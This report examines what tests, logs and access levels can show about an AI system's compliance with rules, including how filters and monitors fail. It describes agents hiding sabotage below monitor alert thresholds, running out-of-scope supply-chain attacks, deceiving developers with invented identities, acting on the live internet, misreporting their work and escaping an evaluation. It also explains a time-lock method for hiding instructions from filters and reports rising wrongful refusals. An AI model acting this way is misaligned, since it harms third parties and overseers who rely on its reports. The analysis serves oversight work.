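# Behavioural Testing and Structural Access as Evidence that AI Systems Comply with Rules

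## Compliance claims, kinds of evidence and levels of access

Laws increasingly set rules for what AI systems may do, and someone has to establish whether a given system obeys them. A compliance claim is a statement that a system meets a specified legal or regulatory requirement. Most of the evidence for such claims comes from behavioural testing, in which a tester gives the system inputs or tasks and judges it by its outputs and actions. The rest comes from structural access, which covers all access beyond querying the system: the numbers inside the model, altered versions of it, logs of what it did in service, and the documents and people behind it.

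Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal using tools, to work on customer accounts. The agent can move money, but a rule forbids it to make any payment that the customer has not confirmed. The bank sends its regulator a test report showing that the agent made no unconfirmed payments across several hundred simulated customer requests. Should the regulator conclude that the agent obeys the rule? Real agents have broken similar rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent incidents a purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator that bypassed the user's confirmation, and a production database that Replit's coding assistant deleted against explicit instructions.

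### Four kinds of claim

"The agent obeys the rule" can mean at least four things, and the bank's report bears on them very unequally.

A compliance claim may be a claim about rates, that violations occur no more often than a stated frequency under stated conditions of use. An example is at most one unconfirmed payment per 100,000 requests from ordinary retail customers. Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance this way. They fix a list of constraints, such as no exposure of personal data, have a language model check every task for breaches, and report the share of tasks with none. They keep this safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% could still have a respectable average.

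A capability claim concerns what the system can do, rather than what it usually does. The bank might claim that its agent cannot get round the transfer limit even when it tries. A real example is Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such harm requires both the stealth of a top human and a working awareness of its own situation, and that the model lacked at least one of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and disputed both the premise that such harm requires these abilities and the tests of whether the model had them. Large losses can occur without stealth, as in 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million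 to one faulty code deployment.

An absence claim is the stronger claim that the system lacks some property altogether, such as a hidden objective or a secret phrase that makes it skip the confirmation step. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but clean test results cannot prove it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot yield guarantees about a system whose internals are hidden.

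Finally, process claims are about how people built the system and how they run it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, imposes duties on how a provider governs its data. Querying the agent is nearly useless for checking these claims, since a badly governed process can still produce a well-behaved agent. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), a proposal for automated compliance checking, describes the resulting error, in which a checker passes a non-compliant system because it lacks the facts that would have failed it. Barrett and colleagues add that in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, tests of the finished product are never treated as sufficient by themselves.

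Compliance with some rules also depends on why a system acted. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because it calculates that this is the only way to avoid a crash. A speed camera records the same thing in both cases, but a regulator deciding whether to certify the car would want to know why it was speeding.

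Whatever its kind, a claim needs edges, or nobody can say what would refute it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose lead author once ran the US agency that supervises national banks, propose a standard way to draw them. A deployment $D$ has the scope

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

where $T$ is the autonomy tier (how much the agent does before a person steps in), $O$ is the setting in which it may operate, $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the classes of action it may and may not take, and $C$ is the set of controls around it. Each element can fail a test of its own. If the approval logs show staff accepting every request by reflex, the claim about autonomy fails. If the bank's documents describe a control that the running configuration lacks, the claim about controls fails. Hsu and colleagues attach all this to one deployment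 and not to a product, on the ground that an agent with read-only credentials in a sandbox is a different risk from the same product with live ones. If the bank ran its several hundred requests against a mock payment tool, the regulator should ask how far the result carries over.

### What a passed test is worth

A passed test supports compliance only as far as a non-compliant system would have been less likely to pass it. In the language of probability, the test multiplies the odds that the system is non-compliant by a likelihood ratio:

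$$\frac{P(\text{non-compliant} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{compliant} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{non-compliant})}{P(\text{compliant})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{non-compliant})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{compliant})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A value near 0 is strong evidence of compliance, and a value of 1 means that the test result is no evidence either way.

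Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to provoke violations. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds no violations, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and a regulator who began at even odds should now think compliance nine times likelier than not. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67, and the same clean result should barely change the regulator's estimate. If it succeeds against 90% of both, the ratio is exactly 1 and a clean result provides no evidence. These illustrative rates show why a high attack success rate is little evidence of a test's worth unless the rate against acceptable systems is also reported.

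Those examples assume a campaign that would usually find a violation if there were one. A fixed list of prompts gives weaker evidence about rare violations. If 520 prompts produce no violations, the likelihood ratio is only 0.77 for a system that does harm once in 1,000 responses compared with one that does harm once in 2,000.

A tester can estimate the top half of the fraction. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the fault, and complains that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. With little work, the bank could copy the agent, disable the copy's confirmation step, and run it through the same several hundred requests. If the tests catch the sabotaged copy every time, the original agent's clean result is meaningful evidence of compliance. If they miss it half the time, the regulator learns that the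 tests are weak.

Calculations based on test results can also make the evidence for compliance look stronger than it is. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets out a deliberately naive calculation in which a badly motivated AI misbehaves on a random 1% of inputs, independently each time. After about a thousand tests with no misbehaviour, the probability of bad motives falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. This result depends on the fixed 1% rate, but a system that can tell a test from real use could misbehave at a different rate in each.

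The calculation is perhaps of limited use in practice. Barrett and colleagues considered whether each piece of DeepMind's evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, but declined to publish numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They instead reported moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top-human stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, and weak support for the broader claim that it lacks such stealth where it matters in deployment. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for the scrutiny it required, but did not find its outputs directly useful. The same seems roughly true of most compliance evidence, where the ratio is more useful as a way to question a test report than as a figure the report should provide.

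### Why an agent's behaviour is hard to sample

A test report covers a sample of an agent's behaviour, and the regulator wants to infer from it everything the agent will do. This works well for a machine that does the same thing every time, but badly for a highly variable system, meaning one whose behaviour differs so much between runs, wordings, settings and dates that a modest sample represents the rest poorly.

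Much of the variety in agents is there by design. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses Miehling and colleagues' distinction between goal autonomy, which only the human user has, and solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. For example, a customer decides that a bill should be paid, and the agent decides how to pay it. The agent may change its method as new information arrives, or recruit other AI systems to help. Reed and colleagues describe regulation as assuming that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its activity, and solution autonomy weakens both assumptions.

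Chance adds to this because a language model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by probability, so the same request can lead to different actions on different occasions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports on an agent built on GPT-5 that attempted every task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% on all ten attempts. Running each task once would not have revealed this gap. GPT-5 is an old model by now, and both figures have probably risen.

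Rabanser and colleagues score this kind of variation. If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. They also score how consistently the agent orders its actions, by counting the edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, and they say that varying sequences complicate compliance audits. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

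Errors are more likely on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a fifty-step task without an error only about 60% of the time. Customers can also type anything, and agents can be sensitive to wording. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" may mishandle "end my plan".

The system itself also changes. Hsu and colleagues warn that when a supplier updates the model, or the bank adds a tool or widens the agent's credentials, an agent that was within bounds can end up outside them without anyone at the institution deciding that it should. Some agents choose their tools while running, from catalogues that nobody had seen at the time of the assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft European standards tolerate varying outputs but require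 the provider to show that the variation stays within the range it assessed. The paper calls this an unsolved engineering problem for agents with many tools and long chains of reasoning.

Some rules about agents can still be tested. If something outside the agent enforces a rule, the agent can't break it, however it goes about its task. Hsu and colleagues ask that software make forbidden actions unavailable, rather than leaving a policy to prohibit them. If the bank's payment system itself rejects any transfer the customer hasn't confirmed, the regulator can mostly examine that system, which is ordinary software, instead of trying to anticipate everything the agent might do. This doesn't work for rules that can't be written as a software check, such as a rule that the agent must treat customers fairly.

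### What the examiner can reach

Casper and colleagues sort access to an AI system into categories that much later work has borrowed, and describing them requires a few terms. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Gradients measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result, so they help testers quickly find inputs that cause failure. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples.

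| Access | What the examiner gets | Techniques it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on another model, automated search without gradients |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus limited internal information, such as output probabilities or some activations | All of the above, plus attacks guided by output probabilities |
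| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model indirectly, without being able to copy its weights | All of the above, plus gradient-based attacks, attacks on internal representations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | The same, plus copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Review of methods and data, use of the developer's source code, tests aimed at what the developer left out |

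The first four rows are successive levels of access. Outside-the-box access is separate from them, since an examiner may hold a company's training records without being able to query the model. De facto white-box access permits every examination technique that full white-box access does, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Other authors use the same terms differently enough to mislead readers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, follow a case close to the bank's, in which a financial adviser's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm holds the logs, prompts and tool-use records. The model's supplier holds the weights and training data, and can check whether somebody poisoned them. The regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to guess at the cause.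 Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the firm's position grey-box, though the firm sees nothing inside the model, while Casper and colleagues would class most of what it holds as outside-the-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) moves custom fine-tuning from white-box to outside-the-box access. A regulator who reads of a "grey-box audit" should therefore ask for a list of what the auditor saw.

Access has other dimensions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to work. They report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and that two had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

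Access also does not settle whether anyone can check a company's claims. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three capacities: assessment (evaluating a system), access (being able to interact with it and obtain data about it) and verification (confirming what others claim about it). The regulator in the example has the bank's assessment but can neither access the system nor verify the bank's claims. In the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, a claim is "asserted" when it rests on evidence that an institution compiles about its own agent, "validated" when it is supported by tests in the agent's actual environment, and "verified" only when a qualified independent assessor runs those same tests. Whether the regulator can insist on verification depends on its legal powers.

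Four instruments often appear in compliance reports. An input filter is a separate program that blocks or flags requests before they reach the model, and an output classifier does the same to the model's outputs. A behavioural test observes the final output, usually from the model and its filters together. Internal inspection examines the computation inside the model that leads to its output. Casper and colleagues stress that black-box access does not let an examiner study the filters apart from the rest of the system. If the bank's agent declined every improper payment in the tests, an outside tester could not tell whether the model had refused or a filter had stopped it. The difference matters once the bank changes the filter or a customer finds a phrasing that gets past it, because a model that had not been refusing by itself might then make the payment.

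## What input filters and output classifiers can show

A company that runs an AI system can usually tell whether the model refused a request or a filter stopped it, because each stage of the system can keep its own log. A regulator who asks for evidence about filters will mostly receive these logs, plus the company's measurements of how often the filters work.

### What each stage records

Suppose somebody with a stolen password asks a bank's AI agent to skip the confirmation step and send money to a new account. The input filter scores how likely the request is to break a rule, and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold the bank chose. If the request passes, the model can refuse it, answer it or start using the payment tool. The output classifier then scores the model's output in the same way.

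| Stage | What its log can hold | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The request, its score, the threshold, the decision | What the model would have done with a blocked request |
| Model | The answer, refusal or tool calls, and any chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) | Whether the model would refuse the same request in other words |
| Output classifier | The output, its score or category, the decision | What happened in the world after an output passed |
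| Account review | Flags per user and the action that staff took | Harm that a user spread over several accounts |

If the input filter stops nine in ten improper requests, the bank's logs show how the model responded to only the remaining tenth. A model that would have complied with all of them can therefore look fairly harmless for a long time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a longer chain of checks for the model, released in September 2026. In higher-risk uses, classifiers trained on the model's activations look for signs that harmful content is coming. If they find any, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check determines whether the content is harmful. In every conversation, a fast classifier also looks for biological, chemical or cyber content and passes whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the response under a taxonomy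 of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. OpenAI may then review, restrict or ban accounts that cross its risk thresholds. A separate monitor checks agents for actions outside the user's instructions.

The records of this chain have gaps. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will keep none of their data, so it can't always explain in detail why the monitor stopped an agent. The monitor doesn't cover one of OpenAI's interfaces, and some requests on another have no conversation identifier, so the system can't join them into one history. A regulator who receives filter logs should ask what share of the traffic they cover.

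### Ten million requests a day

In an invented example, a supplier receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, which would be respectable rates for a real classifier.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (9,999,900) | about 50,000 | about 9,950,000 |

The classifier catches 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also flags about 50,000 harmless ones, because even 0.5% of nearly 10 million is a lot of requests. With $p$ for the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged request is harmful is

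$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.005 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0019$$

or about 1 in 527. If a person needed two minutes to check each flag, the supplier would need some 200 people working eight-hour days to find the 95 real cases.

That is one reason to put a second, slower classifier behind the first. If the second one keeps 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and only 1% of the harmless ones, it leaves about 90 harmful requests among 590 flags, which is few enough for staff to read. However, the system now misses 10 harmful requests a day instead of 5.

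The number of flags is almost useless for estimating the number of violations. If harmful requests doubled overnight from 100 to 200, the first classifier's flags would rise from about 50,095 to about 50,190, and the daily count varies by more than that through chance alone. The supplier could subtract the expected false alarms, but it would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the true rate is 0.49% and the supplier believes it is 0.5%, the estimate is off by 1,000 requests, ten times the original 100 harmful ones.

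Missed requests are even harder to find. The five in this example are among nearly 10 million unflagged requests, so an auditor who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing any of the five. In practice, a supplier measures the classifier's detection rate by running it on requests the supplier already knows are harmful.

### Where a detection rate comes from

A detection rate is an average over the harmful requests used in the test. Suppose 90% of the supplier's test requests are plainly worded and the classifier catches 98% of them, while the other 10% are disguised and it catches 68%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68%, or 95%. If half of the harmful requests in real traffic are disguised, the same classifier catches 83% of them. If users learn that disguises help and all of them use one, it catches 68%.

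Nobody has a random sample of real harmful requests to measure against, because a sample can't include requests that nobody noticed. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on risky or borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators picked out, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in traffic. The test is useful because it is hard, but its results don't estimate how much harm gets through.

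The published figures for Astra show how much the choice of test prompts matters. On OpenAI's own set of severe biological prompts, the model without added safeguards responded safely 99.8% of the time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards on a different set, and it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Adding safeguards shouldn't make a system refuse less, so the gap probably comes from the choice of requests and how each organisation scored the answers, and a compliance report could honestly quote either figure.

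SecureBio's test also measured how often stricter safeguards wrongly refuse benign requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, had refused only 66.2% of the requests in the first group but allowed 99% of the benign ones. Astra refused more of the first group but allowed only 95.3% of the benign requests, so wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. The detection rate alone would not have shown this increase.

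Attackers also choose their requests with the filter in mind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), against 59% for Sol. Some of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI cautions in the system card that it built a fixed set of jailbreaks specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models would be expected to score lower. OpenAI built half of that set with an attacking program that had not helped generate Astra's training data, which makes Astra's high score more convincing.

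Government testers have repeatedly got past strong protections. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that got through several AI-based protections in ChatGPT Agent about half the time. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method for producing bypasses that work across many requests, even against the best-defended systems. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also found new bypasses itself and added mitigations. Four private firms, which could see the blocking decisions at different stages, found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI still thinks a universal bypass probably exists for any model built on deep learning. A detection rate measured before release covers only the attacks known by then.

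### Two impossibility theorems

Better engineering might raise the detection rate, but no filter can protect every model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof concerns a powerful, untrusted model. The filter's builders can query the model while training the filter, but the filter can't see the model's weights when it is in use. The filter must also let most innocent prompts through, since one that blocked everything would be trivially safe.

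Their Theorem 1 concerns input filters. For any sufficiently varied source $G$ of innocent prompts, there exist an adversarial source $G'$ and a language model $M'$ such that prompts from $G'$ can make $M'$ produce harmful output, but no filter that runs significantly faster than $M'$ can distinguish $G'$ from $G$. The adversarial source takes about as long to run as $G$.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve, and running many computers in parallel doesn't help. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver has to compute

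$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes $p$ and $q$. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times in a row. Whoever made the puzzle knows them and can take a short cut, by first reducing $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. With the toy values $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 3$ and $t = 10$, the slow route is ten squarings modulo 77. The short cut reduces $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ to 4 modulo 60, and then $3^4 = 81$, which is 4 modulo 77. Both routes give 4, but only the slow one gets longer in proportion to $t$.

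$G'$ uses such a puzzle to hide an instruction. A language model uses random numbers to pick its words. $G'$ replaces those numbers with a puzzle and a harmful instruction that only the puzzle's solution can decrypt. Both look random to anyone who can't solve the puzzle, so the prompt reads like any other prompt from $G$. $M'$ works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. On innocent prompts, $M'$ almost always behaves exactly like an ordinary model, so ordinary testing wouldn't expose it either.

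All of this depends on the model having enough computing time to solve the puzzle and the filter not having it. Ball and colleagues argue that this gap is realistic because a company could use a filter as powerful as the model in place of the model, and would then have to work out how to align the filter. But the formal theorem assumes a very wide gap. It covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than $t^{\epsilon}$, where $t$ is the number of steps needed to solve the puzzle and $\epsilon$ is some number between 0 and 1, so it does not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing time. If $\epsilon$ were one half and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to fewer than about a million steps.

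Theorem 4 shows that output classifiers can fail even if they run longer than the model. It again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. For every model $M$, there are a model $M'$, about as fast, and a measure of harm $H'$ such that the outputs of $M'$ are harmful according to $H'$, but no efficient classifier can tell them from the outputs of $M$. This time $M'$ hides in its text a puzzle that no efficient program can solve, and the harm depends on the solution. Ball and colleagues think of $H'$ as nature's verdict on the output, which neither the model nor the classifier can look up in advance.

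The theorem applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues have in mind cases such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. Software can easily catch more obvious harms, such as a printed account number.

Both theorems prove that such models exist, but they don't show that any deployed model is one, or how likely that would be. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses that looked contrived have led to real attacks before, as in 2016, when somebody stole over $60 million through such a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. That is a fair reason to take the theorems seriously, but it doesn't help much in estimating the risk from a particular chatbot.

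The results are more worrying for a buyer who has reason to distrust the supplier. Two further theorems cover models that cooperate with attackers, either through a shared secret key or through a public key that the attackers can use. These theorems rest on weaker assumptions and hold against any filter with a feasible running time.

No compliance certificate for a filter can hold for every model that somebody might put behind it, so an assessor has to test the filter and model together, and test them again when either one changes. Ball and colleagues' broader conclusion, that filters outside the model can't make it safe, goes further than their proofs. The proofs also don't cover classifiers that read the model's activations, as some of OpenAI's do, because these classifiers have access to part of the computation in which $M'$ would decrypt its instruction. The theorems don't establish whether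 such classifiers would recognise the decryption.

### Why agents are harder to filter

Filters assess text, but the harm an agent does may not be visible in any piece of text. Suppose the thief asks the bank's agent to add a payee on Monday, raise the daily limit on Tuesday and pay an invoice on Wednesday. Honest customers make requests like these every day, so a classifier that scores them one at a time has nothing to flag, however accurate it is. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI warns that users can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into something harmful.

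False alarms are also more likely in longer tasks. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, independently each time, will flag at least one action in about 63% of harmless tasks that take 200 actions. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned users that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

Sometimes the harm depends on facts that the conversation doesn't contain. OpenAI gives an example from a simulation in which Astra took over old coding tasks from the company's staff. A user had asked for help with duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The same commands would have been acceptable if the user had been entitled to the token and told Astra to use it.

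An attack on a simulated company and an attack on a real one can consist of the same commands, and a classifier can then separate them only if it knows which addresses belong to the simulation. An incident at AISI shows how serious this problem can be. AISI ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

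OpenAI's monitor for agents runs while the agent works, and the company acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. If the bank had such a monitor and it stopped the agent a second after an improper transfer, the bank would have a good record of the violation but would not have prevented it.

OpenAI has also tested how easily an agent can deliberately evade its monitors. It gave Astra real coding tasks in a reconstruction of the company's systems and instructed it to carry out some sabotage and hide it. Astra's evasion rate was close to zero against a monitor that had access to everything the agent did and was tuned to miss as little as possible. OpenAI's production monitor ranks its alarms, and only the top rank pages the security team. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that rank, so the production monitor's detection rate depends on whether lower-ranked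 alarms count.

### Testing the model with its classifiers off

Even if filters stop most violations, testing only the whole product would miss how the model inside it behaves without them, as a test that AISI published in September 2026 shows. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber attacks and placed models in simulations of difficult cyber security challenges. In these simulations, internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the responses of every tool, so the tested models could not reach any real system.

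A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

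The 29.2% is the model's rate in that simulation, not the rate for the product OpenAI sells, which has standard safeguards meant to block such behaviour. If a model attempts a violation in a share $a$ of runs and the safeguards miss a share $m$ of those attempts, violations get through in a share $a \times m$ of runs. If the safeguards missed 5% of attempts, Astra's rate would be about 1.5% and Sol's about 0.3%.

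But a tester who saw only the 1.5% couldn't infer how often the model attempts violations. A model that attempts them in 3% of runs, behind safeguards that miss half, would produce the same figure. If someone bypassed or turned off the safeguards, the first system would commit violations in 29% of runs and the second in 3%.

Testers sometimes turn classifiers off. Sol was running without its cyber classifiers during the AISI incident on the live internet. OpenAI explains in its account of the tests that AISI had disabled them to measure the model's underlying capability. This is the right setup for a claim about capability, because a refusal or a block would make the model look weaker than it is.

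AISI tested capability in the same way later in the year. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled, took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The successor's median run cost $168. The result shows how much now depends on the safeguards, but not that either model could do this to a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no human defenders and some standard protections were off.

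The classifier also needs its own test, which requires many harmful outputs, and a model that refuses well rarely produces them. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the usual refusals, and OpenAI used one in its biological tests of Astra. A tester could use outputs from such a version to measure how much the classifier catches when the model fails to refuse.

Testing the model separately doesn't produce one stable number either. OpenAI's system card gives a different count from AISI's evaluation, in which Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. The count fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. AISI also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

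In OpenAI's own test, the two models ranked in the opposite order. Both were given very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Without production safeguards, Sol pursued the target in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Both results may be correct, because the two tests used different temptations. A regulator who had seen only OpenAI's test would have concluded that the newer model stays within its limits.

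### The case for filters

A company can measure how much its filters reduce harm. OpenAI compared Astra under its standard safeguards with Astra under Daybreak Blue, a less restrictive configuration for vetted security specialists. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a software flaw can be used in an attack) under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission against themselves, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

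These effects are very large, but they are also a drawback, because OpenAI had chosen the tasks as examples of useful defensive work. Since the comparison is between whole configurations, it can't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the model's own refusals.

Filters also make repeated attempts risky. Someone who tries 20 times against a classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent, but would also set off 19 flags on average, enough for the supplier to notice the account. OpenAI's biological safeguards rely partly on this reasoning. The company expects anyone planning serious harm to need tailored help at many steps, so that refusals, blocks and bans add up. The reasoning fails for an attacker who can reuse a reliable bypass.

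There is also some evidence from a real incident, though it comes from an interested party. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented this.

The logs may be more useful to a regulator than the detection rates, because they are direct evidence for claims about process, such as a company's claim to run the risk-management system that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk uses. Good logs show which version of the filter was running, what the threshold was, who changed it, how quickly staff dealt with serious flags and how long a known bypass stayed open. A company that had quietly loosened its threshold or left most of its flags unread would have trouble justifying what they showed.

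The company can make the logs more informative by planting known harmful requests in its own traffic. This checks the filter in the same way that the sabotaged copy of the bank's agent checks whether a behavioural test can find a fault. If the filter normally catches 950 of 1,000 planted requests a day, and that number falls to 800 over a week, the logs show when the fall began and how long the company took to respond. The measurement covers only the kinds of request the company thought to plant, so a regulator may want to supply some of its own.

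## What can be inferred from tests that find no violation

If a system properly handles every test request a regulator supplies, the regulator can only infer an upper limit on how often violations happen. A single violation would have been enough to refute the claim that the system never breaks the rules.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed at the end of September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, in internal tests the model sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

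Any one of those runs would refute the claim that GPT-6.1 Astra always stays within its limits. But OpenAI doesn't require that of its models, since it released GPT-6 Astra even though that model had also overstepped its limits in tests. One complaint against GPT-6.1 Astra was that it showed a higher rate of deception than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and of a bar that the model "didn't quite meet" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

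How much a result of zero violations shows also depends on the number of tests. In the AISI simulations of supply-chain attacks, GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests than the newer models, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes. If GPT-5.5 had the same 6.3% rate as GPT-5.6 Sol, there would still be about a 27% chance of seeing no completed attacks in 20 runs. That chance would fall below 5% only with 47 or more runs.

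### The bound from clean tests

The same calculation works for any rate. If each task has a probability $p$ of a violation, independently of the others, then $n$ tasks all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A tester who wants to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 clean tests.

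| Clean tests | Rate they support | Violations that rate allows in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | below 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | below 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | below 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | below 1 in 10 million | 1 |

A supplier that handles 10 million tasks a day could pass 30,000 tests without a fault and still commit 1,000 violations a day. The bank that claimed at most one unconfirmed payment per 100,000 requests would need 300,000 tests with no violations to support that claim. If the several hundred tests it ran numbered 500, they support only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 170.

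If the true violation rate were at or above the bound, the tests would have at most a 5% chance of finding no violation. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. That chance also depends on what the regulator had reason to believe before the tests.

The number of times the company ran the test also matters. A system that violates the rule once in 10,000 tasks on average has a 5% chance of passing a test of 30,000 tasks, so a company that quietly ran the test 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean report to submit. The regulator should therefore ask for the results of every run.

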